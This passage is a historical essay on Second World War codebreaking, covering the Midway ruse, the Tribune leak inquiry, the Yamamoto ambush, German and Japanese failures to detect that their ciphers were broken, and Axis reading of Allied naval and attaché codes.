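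The Japanese used pairs of letters to stand for places, and pairs beginning with A stood for American ones. As early as March, codebreakers in the Philippines had identified AF as Midway, a tiny atoll about 1,200 miles northwest of Pearl Harbor. Pruitt, writing for History.com, mentions a Japanese aircraft that used the letters that month in a report on the weather near the atoll.

Some of the navy's analysts in Washington thought AF was not a place, while others suggested it was Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii. The staff of Admiral Richmond Turner, the navy's chief war planner, expected an offensive towards Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in mid-June. Around 20 May, during an argument about who commanded Japan's northern force, Turner ordered that the codebreaking centres "are to assume that Admiral Turner's views are correct".

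General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, had a better objection. He told Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese could do, which included bombing Oahu, rather than what they seemed to intend. If the messages had been a trick, a fleet waiting off Midway would have left Oahu exposed. Nimitz took the possibility seriously and had one of his captains argue against the codebreakers at every opportunity, but the captain never gave him enough reason to change his mind.

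### The water shortage

Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Hypo, suggested a way to settle the question. He had learned about Midway's water supply while working at the University of Hawaii, and he knew that an undersea cable still connected the atoll to Oahu. Headquarters could use the cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to order Midway to report by radio, in plain English, that its distilling plant had broken down. On 22 May the American unit in Melbourne published a decrypt in which Japanese naval intelligence reported that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

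Parker wrote in 1993 that he had found no direct evidence that anyone had planned this. He later published a letter from Donald Showers, who as an ensign had sat at the desk next to Holmes's and heard the whole conversation (Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*). Showers and Holmes disagreed about whose desk the group had stood around, but this does not affect the main point.

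By 16 May, when Nimitz ordered two carriers back from the South Pacific, he and Admiral Ernest King, the navy's commander in Washington, already agreed almost completely that the Japanese were going to Midway. The ruse came later and removed the remaining doubt about AF, although popular accounts often credit it with discovering the target. It carried almost no risk to the source, since a water shortage at a remote base would not make an enemy suspicious.

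### What Nimitz still had to leave to the battle

On 25 May Hypo solved the separate cipher that concealed dates in Japanese messages. Rochefort correctly predicted attacks on the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. On 27 May the Japanese navy introduced a new cipher for JN-25, and the Americans could read almost nothing sent from then on. If the change had come at the beginning of May, Nimitz would not have had the messages that revealed the direction and date of the attack.

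Nimitz now knew the target, the timetable, the direction of approach and most of the ships in the attacking forces. He did not know where the carriers were, because they kept radio silence at sea. He also did not know that Yamamoto was following with battleships. The Melbourne unit had wrongly concluded that the admiral would not take command at sea, and Hypo located him only on 6 June, by direction finding. Safford's *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020) describes Rochefort and his colleagues anxiously checking for new evidence each day until a patrol plane reported Japanese ships on the morning of 3 June.

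Parker counts 129 Japanese warships and submarines in the two operations, against 73 American ones, but Yamamoto had scattered his ships across the northern Pacific. At Midway he had four carriers with 229 aircraft, while the Americans had three carriers with 234 and another 110 aircraft on the atoll. The *Yorktown*, one of the American carriers, had reached Pearl Harbor with battle damage on 27 May and sailed again on the 30th. Decrypts had allowed Nimitz to gather nearly everything he had at the one place where the numbers were about even.

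The American airmen still had to win the battle. On the morning of 4 June, aircraft from Midway and torpedo planes from the American carriers attacked the Japanese carriers without hitting any of them, and the Japanese shot down most of the torpedo planes. Dive-bombers from the *Enterprise* didn't find the enemy where they expected. Their leader then saw a lone Japanese destroyer hurrying north and followed its course to the carriers. His aircraft and the *Yorktown*'s arrived at almost the same moment, while the Japanese fighters were low over the water, and wrecked three carriers within minutes. The fourth carrier's aircraft crippled the *Yorktown* before the Americans destroyed that carrier too.

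Japanese listeners had noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected that an American force was at sea. The Americans were also lucky that Yamamoto did not pass this on to his carriers. He may have assumed that they had heard it from Tokyo, or he may have been unwilling to break radio silence.

### What the *Tribune* printed

On Sunday 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* ran a front-page story headlined "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". It named the Japanese ships in each force, reported that the navy had expected a feint at one base and a real attack at another, and credited "reliable sources in Naval Intelligence". The story did not mention codes, but its list matched a secret message that Nimitz had sent to his commanders on 31 May, and an intelligence officer found the same misspelled ship names in both, according to HistoryNet.

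The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been aboard the carrier *Lexington* when the Japanese sank it in the Coral Sea in May, and behaved so bravely that its captain recommended him for a medal. He travelled home with the survivors on the transport *Barnett*. Nimitz's message was not addressed to the *Barnett*, but Commander Morton Seligman, the *Lexington*'s second-in-command, had arranged for his radio officers to decipher all the fleet's messages. The courier was supposed to show each one to a few authorized officers and never let it out of his sight, but Seligman, who outranked him and shared a suite with Johnston, sometimes read messages aloud or passed them around in his cabin.

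Officers who visited on the evening of 31 May saw a pencilled list of the Japanese ships on Seligman's table. Johnston first told the navy that he had picked up the details from officers' conversation, but he came back the same afternoon and admitted that he had found a list while packing and copied it. Prados (2017), in *Secrecy and Leaks*, adds that Johnston's editor, Loy Maloney, supplied the false Washington dateline and the reference to naval intelligence.

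### Why nobody was indicted

President Roosevelt, whom the *Tribune* had attacked for years, wanted a prosecution. William Mitchell, the lawyer in charge of the case, soon saw that it was weak. The Espionage Act required proof that the accused had meant to harm the United States, and it mainly covered handing over documents. Johnston had submitted a story rather than a document, and Maloney apparently did not know that it came from a secret document. The navy had forgotten to have Johnston sign the usual promise to submit his articles to its censors, and the press code did not forbid naming enemy ships. Mitchell also warned that a jury might blame the navy's carelessness as much as the newspaper, and that a trial would draw attention to the codebreaking.

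The government went ahead anyway, and a grand jury met in Chicago in August. King then refused to let any of his intelligence officers testify. The jurors indicted nobody. (Parker writes that they had returned indictments on 7 July, but the court records show none.)

The testimony stayed sealed until the historian Elliot Carlson sued for its release. *Elliot Carlson, et al. v. United States of America* (Wood, 2016), a federal appeals court ruling, held that judges could open such records for their historical value, and the transcripts came out that December. In them, Seligman denied any specific knowledge of the message until Mitchell produced a copy with his initials on it. He then conceded that he might have made notes. Johnston, whom nobody questioned, repeated his story about the list and said he thought the article had gone to the censors.

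Carlson told the *Tribune* that on the fifth day the jurors were waiting for codebreakers to explain what harm the story had done, and gave up when none appeared (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017, *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code*). His account is a reasonable inference, but grand juries deliberate in private and the transcripts do not record the jurors' reasons.

### Did the story make Japan change its code?

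On 15 August 1942 the Japanese navy changed the cipher again, and the Americans worked around the clock for nearly four months to break the new version, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Midway Story Never Ends* (2007). The change left them unable to read the messages a week after US Marines landed on Guadalcanal. The US Navy's codebreakers in Washington blamed Johnston. The previous change had come only eighty days earlier, and the Japanese were also tightening other procedures.

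But an interval of eighty days was not unusual. *Breaking of JN-25* (Oleson, 2021) lists new additive books in about June 1941, in August and on 4 December. The first two came about as close together, and no newspaper report had prompted the August change.

Carlson argues that if the Japanese had known of the break, they would have replaced JN-25 with a completely different system. But a navy that only suspects a break may settle for a small improvement, as Dönitz did when he added a fourth wheel to Enigma. The FBI's inquiry into who could have carried the news home is more useful. Japan's diplomats from Washington had been allowed only the *New York Times*, which had not printed the story. But about 500 other Japanese were due to leave on the same exchange ship on 18 June, and the FBI admitted that those who had been at liberty could have read anything. The news could therefore have reached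 Tokyo, but nobody has shown that it did, and the change to JN-25 was more likely routine.

The prosecution probably increased the danger. The gossip columnist Walter Winchell announced that the navy had decoded Japan's "secret messages", which the *Tribune* had never claimed. The attorney general held a press conference about the case. On 15 August, the day the cipher changed, the British naval delegation in Washington wrote to King that a trial would expose the source further.

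### The killing of Yamamoto

On 13 April 1943 a Japanese headquarters at Rabaul, in New Guinea, radioed the timetable for Yamamoto's upcoming tour of his forward bases. The Americans deciphered most of it within a day or so. He would leave Rabaul on the morning of 18 April in a bomber, escorted by six fighters, and land two hours later on Ballale, a small island near Bougainville. Yamamoto was known for his punctuality, and long-range P-38 fighters from Guadalcanal could just reach him.

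Nimitz asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether the Japanese had anyone better to take Yamamoto's place. Layton later recalled replying that killing Yamamoto would be as if the Japanese had shot down Nimitz. Nimitz authorized Admiral William Halsey, the South Pacific commander, to attack. Some accounts say that Roosevelt personally approved the killing, but historians have not found a written order from him.

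Sixteen P-38s flew more than 400 miles low over the sea and reached Bougainville at almost the same minute as the Japanese. They shot down Yamamoto's bomber and a second one carrying his chief of staff, who survived. One American pilot did not return.

The Americans' cover story was that coastwatchers, who stayed behind Japanese lines with radios, had seen Yamamoto board his plane. This was much weaker than the British cover in the Mediterranean, because the Japanese had heard no sighting report before the attack. The P-38s had also taken off about half an hour before Yamamoto, so they could not have been responding to a report of his departure, although the Japanese did not know when the P-38s had left.

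The story did little to stop gossip among the Americans. The pilots had known whom they were hunting, and the news spread around Guadalcanal that day. Some of the pilots later talked to an Associated Press reporter, but censors suppressed the article. The US government kept quiet until Japan announced Yamamoto's death on 21 May.

Under the threshold rule, if the attack made the Americans ten percentage points more likely to lose JN-25, Yamamoto's death had to be worth at least a tenth of the value they still expected from the code. His death deprived Japan of its most admired commander and damaged morale. But his successor, Mineichi Koga, followed much the same strategy, and Yamamoto could not have fixed Japan's shortage of carriers and trained pilots. The Americans also knew from experience how losing JN-25 would affect them, because they had fought without being able to read it in late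 1942.

The attack on Yamamoto was worthwhile only if it added very little to the risk that Japan would discover the codebreaking. Nimitz had some reason to think so, since Japan had kept its code system after Midway and American fighters already operated over the Solomons. But nobody seems to have estimated the risk carefully, and Japan's failure to realize that its code had been broken does not prove that Nimitz was right to rely on that failure.

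### Marshall's letters to Dewey

In September 1944 General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, feared that the presidential election would expose the secret. Republicans were preparing to accuse Roosevelt of ignoring warnings of Pearl Harbor in Japanese messages. Their candidate, Governor Thomas Dewey of New York, already knew that the Americans had been reading Japan's diplomatic cipher in 1941, but not that Japan was still using it.

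Marshall wrote to Dewey on 25 September without telling Roosevelt. Colonel Carter Clarke of army intelligence delivered the letter in civilian clothes. Dewey stopped reading when he reached a request to keep the rest to himself. He thought the promise might prevent him from using what he had learned elsewhere, suspected that Roosevelt was behind the letter, and found it hard to believe that the Japanese had not changed their ciphers. Two days later Marshall sent a second letter, which left Dewey free to use whatever he already knew. Dewey read it after Marshall agreed by telephone to let him keep it and show it to an adviser.

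King had told the Chicago jurors nothing, and they had seen no reason to indict. Marshall, however, had to tell Dewey, the president's opponent, about the codebreaking in order to protect it. He explained that the Allies' main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was the reports of the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, and that without decrypts the American fleet would almost certainly have been 3,000 miles out of place at the time of Midway. This was a fuller account than most American generals ever received, and Marshall had no way to make Dewey keep it secret. Dewey did not mention the ciphers in his campaign, and he lost the election in November.

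## Why did Germany and Japan go on trusting their ciphers, and who did find out?

Germany and Japan both received warnings that the Allies were reading their messages, and German officers investigated the security of Enigma several times. They found it easier to believe in captured codebooks, traitors and radar than in codebreaking on the scale of Bletchley's. Soviet agents in Britain, however, told Moscow about Ultra, and some of the Polish and French officers who knew of the early successes against Enigma were held by the Germans for part of the war.

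### The decrypts in Poland

Germany had its first warning in 1939, soon after it invaded Poland. Meyer reconstructs what happened in *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top secret NSA article. The Germans found decrypts of their own messages among captured Polish papers, and prisoners told them that a Polish project called Wicher had broken Enigma. One German officer later recalled three messages from a cruiser in Spanish waters in 1937. The investigators also noticed that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students from Poznań unusually high salaries.

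The German army's experts studied Enigma again and found the weakness the Poles had exploited, the repetition of the message setting in each indicator. But they thought an attack would take a special machine or very long work on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed it. The Poles had in fact built such a machine, the bomba. In 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the setting twice and considered the matter closed. Whenever more evidence of the Polish success turned up, they could attribute it to a fault they had already corrected.

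### Germany's warning to Japan

In late April 1941 Hans Thomsen, the senior German diplomat in Washington, reported to Berlin that the State Department could read Japan's diplomatic cipher. A German official warned the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who cabled Tokyo in early May. Tokyo asked its ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, whether his codes were safe. Nomura first replied that his staff took strict precautions. About two weeks later he reported that the Americans were reading some Japanese codes, but that he did not know which.

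The Japanese foreign ministry kept using Purple but tightened its rules on who could handle it. Officials in Tokyo could accept that there was a leak without doubting their best cipher, because the warning did not identify a machine or a method and the Americans were also reading simpler Japanese codes. The Americans followed the whole exchange in Purple decrypts.

Japan reacted much more strongly to the search of its Lisbon embassy, when it replaced a code simply because strangers had been near it.

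### Dönitz and the inquiry of October 1941

The German navy held an inquiry after the British rounded up its Atlantic supply ships in June 1941. In September Admiral Dönitz, whose U-boats were missing more and more convoys, asked whether the enemy was reading his orders. The naval staff told him that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question", but ordered a full investigation. On 28 September Dönitz learned that a British submarine had surprised two of his boats at a remote meeting place in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that "either our ciphers have been compromised or treason is involved".

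The historian Timothy Mulligan studied the resulting report, dated 24 October, in a 1985 article that the Naval Submarine League has summarized. The investigators chose four incidents and looked for the most likely source of Britain's knowledge in each.

| Incident | The investigators' explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September placed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way there | The boats had radioed their positions west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
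| The British submarine at the meeting place | A single submarine was hardly a trap, and was probably scouting likely refuelling places |
| The British capture of the supply ship *Gedania* and of U-570 | Both crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks |
| A British order of 17 September that seemed to route ships around the U-boats' patrols | Sightings, direction finding and very efficient staff work |

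None of these explanations was foolish, and the one for U-570 was probably right about the codebooks. The investigators even noticed that U-111 had named the meeting place in a radio message. But they explained each incident separately and did not ask how likely it was that the British had learned so much four times by four different routes. That month, Bletchley was reading U-boat messages an average of 26 hours after transmission, and all fifteen Allied convoys avoided Dönitz's patrol lines.

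The investigators worried more about treason, because too many offices could read the U-boats' messages. The navy therefore limited access to the U-boats' new key, Shark, to eight commands and six flotillas. This precaution would not have kept Bletchley out, but the fourth wheel did so four months later.

In December Dönitz heard from a "special source" that U-570's crew had indeed destroyed its cipher papers. Mulligan thinks the news may have come in a coded letter from a captured crewman. British intelligence may have let the letter through, or even supplied the information, to reassure the Germans. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, claims more generally that when decrypts showed the Germans were suspicious, the Allies could respond to their specific doubts.

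### The agent in Washington

Dönitz raised the question again in February 1943. The naval staff again judged the cipher safe and concentrated on Allied radar. The U-boats' successes in March reassured him. After the U-boats' defeat in May, the navy treated rumours of broken codes as Allied propaganda meant to damage the crews' morale.

On 10 August German military intelligence passed on a much more specific warning from a source in the US Navy Department, who said the Allies had been deciphering the orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014) quotes the message and describes the source as a Swiss-American secretary in a high position. He may have been a German agent, or he may have talked to Swiss officials who passed the news on. Meyer writes that German intelligence considered him its best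 agent in Washington.

The navy also had recent evidence of its own. Between 3 and 11 August, Allied forces had appeared at every U-boat meeting place, a sharp change from the weeks before.

The naval security department answered that the Allies could not possibly be reading its messages continuously. It admitted that they might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken U-boat, and ordered all stations to alter their Enigma settings with a secret keyword. Each station held the keyword in a sealed envelope. A British history of the work on naval Enigma explains the procedure with the word DANZIG:

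- D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the operator added 4 to each wheel number. Wheels 2, 7 and 5 became 6, 3 and 1, since he counted on from 8 to 1.
- A, N and Z moved the three ring settings by 1, 14 and 26 places.
- I is the ninth letter, so he moved every letter on the plugboard list nine places.

To undo the keyword's changes, an enemy with a captured key list would have had to try only 208 combinations, from 8 shifts of the wheel numbers and 26 of the plugboard letters. The keyword would have slowed such an enemy only a little, and it hardly hindered the bombes, which searched for whatever setting the Germans were actually using.

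Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) sums up the response to the warning as "little action". That is a fair description of the result, but the navy did take some steps. Meyer records that it conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read the U-boat cipher for a short time in 1943. But it insisted that they could have done so only with all the cipher papers and the keyword. After the Allies attacked a submarine and the tanker *Brake* as they met in the Indian Ocean in March 1944, the navy began introducing separate settings for individual boats, which caused the codebreakers serious trouble from late 1944.

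Meyer uses the case to dispute the principle behind the Allied rules, that a source is lost once the enemy learns of it. An enemy may receive a correct report, disbelieve part of it and choose a remedy that fails. But the Allies could not have counted on this, and even failed remedies made the codebreakers' work harder.

### What German experts knew about Enigma

By 1943 some German cryptographers knew that someone with a suitable crib could in theory solve the army's Enigma, according to the Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), an American review based on interrogations and captured papers. In July 1944 naval experts wrote that they could imagine a machine for solving naval Enigma, but they had none and did not think the question important enough to justify building one.

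Later that year the navy gave the problem to a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, who found a method within months. He needed a crib of 25 letters, according to the Army Security Agency (Meyer says 50). For the three-wheel machine, he proposed a catalogue of 70,000 punched cards, which an enemy could have made at the start of the war and used until the end. Sorting the cards for one crib would take about 220 machine-hours, so ten sorting machines could test a crib in a day. The bombes were much faster, but Frowein's method was still practical for a government. He received a decoration, and the navy ordered changes to the wheels, but too late to matter.

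The army's experts were more suspicious than the navy's. In 1944 they called the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate from the point of view of security" and discussed attacks that used large-scale machinery. They also suspected that some cipher clerks were deliberately choosing settings that would help the Allies.

The earlier studies had failed mainly because the experts worked without real messages. The armed services did not let their cryptanalysts monitor German traffic, so the analysts assumed that operators followed the instructions. One expert calculated that a network could safely send 20,000 letters a day with one key, but he could not know how many of those letters were standard phrases and repeated reports that an enemy could use as cribs.

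The Germans also had an improved Enigma wheel ready, with notches the operator could rearrange so that an enemy could not predict when the next wheel would turn. The Army Security Agency judged that general use of it would probably have stopped the Allies from reading Enigma after 1942. The manufacturer was ready to produce it in February 1943, but the authorities put off a decision because they still thought Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

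### Why other explanations seemed more likely

In *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff blames the failure of a whole intelligence system more than any flaw in the machine. Part of her explanation is faith in large numbers, also the subject of her earlier *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003). To people who knew only punch cards and tabulating machines, the enormous number of Enigma's settings seemed to rule out a practical attack. This explains the confidence of commanders better than that of specialists such as Frowein, who knew that an attacker did not have to try every setting. The specialists underestimated how much money, machinery and staff the Allies would devote to the work.

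The inquiries were also far from independent, because the naval communications service investigated the same ciphers it used and protected. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptologist at the armed forces high command, had helped develop the plugboard Enigma. Even after the war, he would not state as fact that the Poles had broken it. Meyer suggests that men of his standing found it hard to believe that a few young mathematicians had done what they could not.

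Divisions between the services made it harder to put the evidence together. Fenner never saw the captured Polish documents because an army captain on bad terms with his office kept them. The high command's experts did not hear of the August 1943 warning because Hitler had ordered that secrets be restricted to those who needed them. Meyer doubts that the navy ever learned of the decrypts found in Poland, although naval officers attended some later interrogations of Polish prisoners. Nobody followed up a remark by an Allied prisoner in North Africa that the British and Americans shared a very large "park" of punch-card machines. The interrogators had probably misunderstood the name of Bletchley Park.

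The Germans also had good reason to suspect radar, direction finding and treason. The Allies had excellent radar and direction finders, and French files captured in 1940 showed that a man in the German high command had sold cipher keys to France. German codebreakers were reading important Allied naval messages and found nothing in them to show that Enigma was broken. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still used this argument in a book published in 1970. He did not allow for how carefully the Allies kept Ultra out of the ciphers his service could read.

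Some invented numbers illustrate how these beliefs could survive so much evidence. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Enigma is broken, or odds of 1 to 19. He then learns of five independent incidents, each twice as likely if Enigma is broken as if it is not. The odds double five times, to 32 to 19, and his belief rises to about 63 percent. But if a reconnaissance flight explains each incident almost as well as a broken Enigma would, the ratio for each might be only 1.1 instead of 2. Five such incidents multiply the odds by 1.1^5, or about 1.61, and his belief rises only to about 8 percent.

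| What the officer believes at first | Ratio for each incident | Belief that Enigma is broken after five incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.1 | 8 percent |
| 5 percent, and he starts again from there each time | 2 | Never above 10 percent |
| One in a million | 2 | 0.003 percent |
| 5 percent, with another 20 percent for treason | 2 for either cause | 18 percent, with 73 percent for treason |

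The third row resembles the navy's method in October 1941 of taking the incidents one at a time. The fourth shows the effect of extreme faith that the number of settings kept the cipher safe. In the last row, treason explains the incidents just as well as codebreaking does, so its share grows by the same factor. The officer becomes almost certain that something is wrong but still thinks treason is four times as likely as codebreaking.

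He could tell the two explanations apart only with a test that would come out differently depending on which was true. The American trick with Midway's water supply was such a test. The Germans could have sent a false meeting place in Enigma, using a fresh key held by only two trusted officers, and watched whether Allied aircraft came. Meyer mentions no German experiment like this.

Allied naval staffs were also slow to accept that the enemy was reading one of their ciphers. German experts worried more about physical capture than about mathematical attack. Meyer notes that they restricted one teleprinter cipher after losing a machine in North Africa, but had complete confidence in Tunny, which Bletchley was reading in great volume. The Allies did not capture a Tunny machine until the war in Europe was over.

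### The people who knew

John Cairncross, a British civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled decrypts to his Soviet contact in London. Kim Philby in MI6 and Anthony Blunt in MI5, the domestic security service, were also Soviet agents with access to Ultra. The invented informants in Britain's official summaries therefore did not hide the source from Soviet intelligence. Cairncross could also supply the text of messages before British officials had decided what Moscow should see. According to Meyer, the Russians apparently knew about Enigma by 1942, when they asked the British codebreakers for details. The British had feared that the Germans would learn the secret by reading Soviet messages, but there is no sign that they did.

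The Germans had a more direct chance to learn from their prisoners that Enigma could be broken. In 1943 the army's chief signals officer ordered new interrogations of captured Poles. A major and a lieutenant colonel who had held senior posts in the Warsaw cipher bureau confirmed that Poland had read part of the German army's Enigma messages for several years before the war. They said a German change had stopped the work, but they were unsure when. The interrogator, a cryptographer named Pietsch, did not bother to ask for details of the method. His colleagues concluded that the Poles had exploited old mistakes and that current messages were safe.

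Meyer thinks the two officers were too senior to explain the mathematics. The Germans also arrested Gustave Bertrand, the French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles, but he did not reveal the secret. They apparently also captured some of the Polish codebreakers, who were trying to escape to Spain. The Germans imprisoned them without finding out who they were, and never questioned them about Enigma.

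## What did the Axis read of Allied messages?

While the Germans still trusted Enigma, their codebreakers were reading messages that officers in London and Washington thought safe. The German navy tracked Atlantic convoys for much of 1942 and 1943 by reading the convoy cipher, and Rommel received decrypted American reports on the British army in Egypt. Germany had lost both sources by the summer of 1943, largely because Ultra revealed them to the Allies. The Axis never broke the Allies' best cipher machines during the war.

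### The convoy cipher

B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, had an easier task than Bletchley because the Royal Navy still relied on codebooks and disguising numbers, a system much like JN-25. Chris Intel Corner's *British cryptologic security failures in WWII* (2014), a blog article based largely on archives, reports that the Royal Navy kept the same main books from 1934 until August 1940. The navy also sent routine messages in one of them without the disguising numbers, which let German and Italian codebreakers learn the meanings of its code groups in peacetime. Some groups in the cipher book stood for both a word and a place with the same first letters, such as "make" and "Malta", so a codebreaker who found one meaning could guess the other.

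Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies shared for Atlantic convoys, came into use in June 1941. B-Dienst began to break it that December and had reconstructed parts of the codebook by February 1942. Italian officers later told the Allies that the Axis had also obtained copies of the book.

The Allies enciphered too many messages with too few disguising numbers. Each table had about 15,000 of them, and in November 1942 operators enciphered 220,000 groups with the Atlantic table. At that volume, they would have used each number about fifteen times if one table had lasted all month, and about five times with a new table every ten days, as in 1943. According to the US Navy's wartime history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a codebreaker who had the codebook could usually read part of a message once three messages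 had used the same numbers. Convoy messages also followed a fixed pattern of sailing reports, meeting points and instructions for stragglers, and their distinctive call signs made them easy to pick out.

Estimates differ on how much B-Dienst read. The Army Security Agency's *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II* (1946), based on captured papers and interrogations, puts the share at almost 100 percent from the end of 1941 to the middle of 1943. The Naval Historical Review gives 80 percent for December 1942, followed by an interruption until February, when the British had changed their procedures. The lower figure is more plausible because it allows for this gap.

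B-Dienst often read the messages too late. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a British list, includes six cases involving No. 3, in which the information took between 2 and 20 days to appear in a German message. But the British could not read Shark, the U-boats' key, for most of that year, so the list may leave out the fastest cases. By early 1943 B-Dienst had tripled its staff for No. 3 and sometimes read an order to a convoy 10 to 20 hours before the ships carried it out.

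The battle around convoy HX 229 in March 1943 shows how U-boat Command probably used such an order. On 13 March the Allies told the convoy to turn east, away from U-boats near Newfoundland. The next day, about 26 hours after the order, U-boat Command was still forming a patrol line across the old route when it sent the boats east at high speed. No U-boat had yet sighted the convoy. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another part of the US Navy's history, concludes that the Germans had probably read the order, but not all of it, because they placed their new lines slightly too far north. A U-boat that had left the group to refuel found the convoy by accident on 16 March. The Germans called the resulting attack their greatest success yet against a convoy.

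### How Ultra exposed the leak

American codebreakers working on U-boat messages had become suspicious in February, when U-boat Command rearranged three groups of boats within half an hour to catch convoy ON 166. They warned naval headquarters on 26 February but could not prove that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3. German orders often began by announcing that a convoy was expected, but the Germans might have learned this from agents, aircraft or the regular sailing schedule. German investigators faced the same difficulty with Enigma. For proof, the Americans needed a German message that closely matched a particular Allied one.

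The best evidence was in messages that the Germans had enciphered twice, for officers only, which the Americans often could not read promptly. The codebreakers also lacked many of the Allied orders they needed for comparison. Allied naval communications were so complicated that nobody seemed to know how many times, or in which ciphers, the navies had sent a particular message.

In May the codebreakers tried variations of *ein erwarteter Geleitzug* ("an expected convoy") as a crib on three officers-only messages. One message gave the position of convoy HX 237 at 11:30 p.m. German time on 6 May. When they finally got access to the convoy files, they found that an escort had reported its position for exactly that time. The two positions were less than two miles apart, and the German one was just the middle of a square on the U-boats' chart.

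The British had recorded earlier cases, but the Allies did not act on them until the evidence of May. The British first proposed changing the disguising numbers every week until a new codebook was ready. More signs appeared that the Germans were reading the messages, and on 10 June 1943 the navies replaced Naval Cypher No. 3 with No. 5. Printing and distributing enough tables was a serious problem, because every ship and shore station had to have the same ones before anyone could use them.

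The Germans had given the Americans this proof by ignoring their own rules. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* describes a captured bulletin that allowed officers to send urgent information from decrypts only in exceptional cases, reworded and without its source. The bulletin warned that a change of cipher could destroy months or even years of work. But in May U-boat Command was losing boats rapidly and passed on everything it could. By Axelrod and Iliev's rule, the owner of a source has good reason to take more risks with it as its future value declines. By then, however, the U-boats were too weak to gain much from the risk.

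The American codebreakers believed that B-Dienst also read No. 5 in October and November 1943, but Chris Intel Corner writes that the Germans were finally unable to read the new book. The American evidence may have come from a different leak. In October the escort had asked for its meeting points to be broadcast to merchant ships, and in November a broadcast to merchant ships repeated the route for stragglers. The Germans knew that route but not the convoy's own. They had captured the merchant ships' codebooks and could read such broadcasts, so they did not need No. 5 to learn the meeting points or the stragglers' route. In December 1943 the British began enciphering the positions in merchant messages, which greatly reduced the value of this source.

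### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, reported to Washington by radio on British troops, equipment and plans. He used the Black Code, named after the colour of its binding. An Italian employee of the American embassy in Rome had helped Italian intelligence copy the codebook and tables. The Italians put the originals back, so the Americans did not know to replace the code. The Italians gave the Germans decoded messages but not the complete code, which German codebreakers then broke themselves.

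Flicke, in *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, gives an example from his work in German codebreaking. One morning at about eight, Fellers reported that British parachutists would attack Rommel's airfields that night. A cryptanalyst in Berlin had the message at nine, and Rommel had its contents by half past eleven. The attackers came shortly after midnight and succeeded only at one airfield, where the warning had been disregarded. An editor's note cautions that Flicke habitually exaggerated the importance of codebreaking. But the Warfare History Network also reports that the Germans could decode and translate one of Fellers's messages in about two hours.

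Flicke is probably wrong to date the source from July 1941, which would mean that Rommel had it before the British offensive that November. Cesare Amè, the head of Italian military intelligence, wrote that his service got the code just before Italy declared war on the United States in December, and Hinsley says the Germans read the messages from January to June 1942. Rommel had another source before that. The Germans had captured two copies of the British army's main codebook in 1940, and they read messages sent in that code from August 1941 to January 1942. According to the official British history, quoted by Chris Intel Corner, the Germans learned at least as much about the Eighth Army's strength and organization as the British learned about Rommel's.

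Ultra began to expose the leak in Cairo on 24 April 1942. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* describes an Enigma message of that date that cited a "particularly reliable source" on a planned British offensive in Libya. According to the message, the British would not be ready before June, which would be too late.

Fellers changed to a new system on 29 June, more than two months after that message. The British first had to find out who was supplying the information, and when they warned Washington in June, some American officers suspected that Britain itself had been reading the code. Flicke blamed the loss on a German radio play that featured the American attaché in Cairo and was broadcast two days before the messages stopped. The play may have existed, but the British already had better evidence of a leak.

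### Other losses

The German air force read RAF messages in the Middle East until November 1942. According to its chief cryptanalyst, his staff could decipher most of the 200 to 400 messages they intercepted each day, usually after five to ten days. German codebreakers also read a cipher that the British Foreign Office shared with the armed services. Germany had captured the codebook at the consulate in Bergen in May 1940, and the British did not replace it until June 1943. Chris Intel Corner (2011) notes that reading this cipher allowed Germany to follow Britain's negotiations with Turkey.

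The German post office ran a station in the occupied Netherlands that unscrambled radiotelephone calls between Britain and the United States. The scrambler divided a voice into bands of pitch and mixed them up, and German engineers learned to reverse this as people spoke. Callers knew the line was not secure and were supposed to be careful, which limited what the Germans could learn. In 1943 the Allies introduced SIGSALY, a much more secure telephone system for their leaders. The Army Security Agency found that the Germans never broke it.

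The Japanese had less success. They apparently received intelligence from a compromised American War Department code, but could not read the US Navy's main machine cipher. They relied largely on patterns in radio traffic, which gave them a hint of American movements before Midway. The Germans also made good use of such patterns. According to a German air force officer, no raid by the American Eighth Air Force came as a surprise.

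### The ciphers that held

Britain's main cipher machine, Typex, was based on the commercial version of Enigma. Erskine (1997) explains in *The Development of Typex* why it was much harder to break. Its wheels had nine notches, compared with one or two on Enigma's, so they moved less predictably. The British army and RAF also had at least 120 different wheel wirings between them by the end of the war, while the German army and air force used the same five wheels throughout their networks. Even if the Germans had discovered the wiring for one British network, it would not have helped them with another.

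One model of Typex, introduced in late 1943, came with fourteen sets of wheel wiring, each of which could go in either way round. The operator used five of them at a time, which gave

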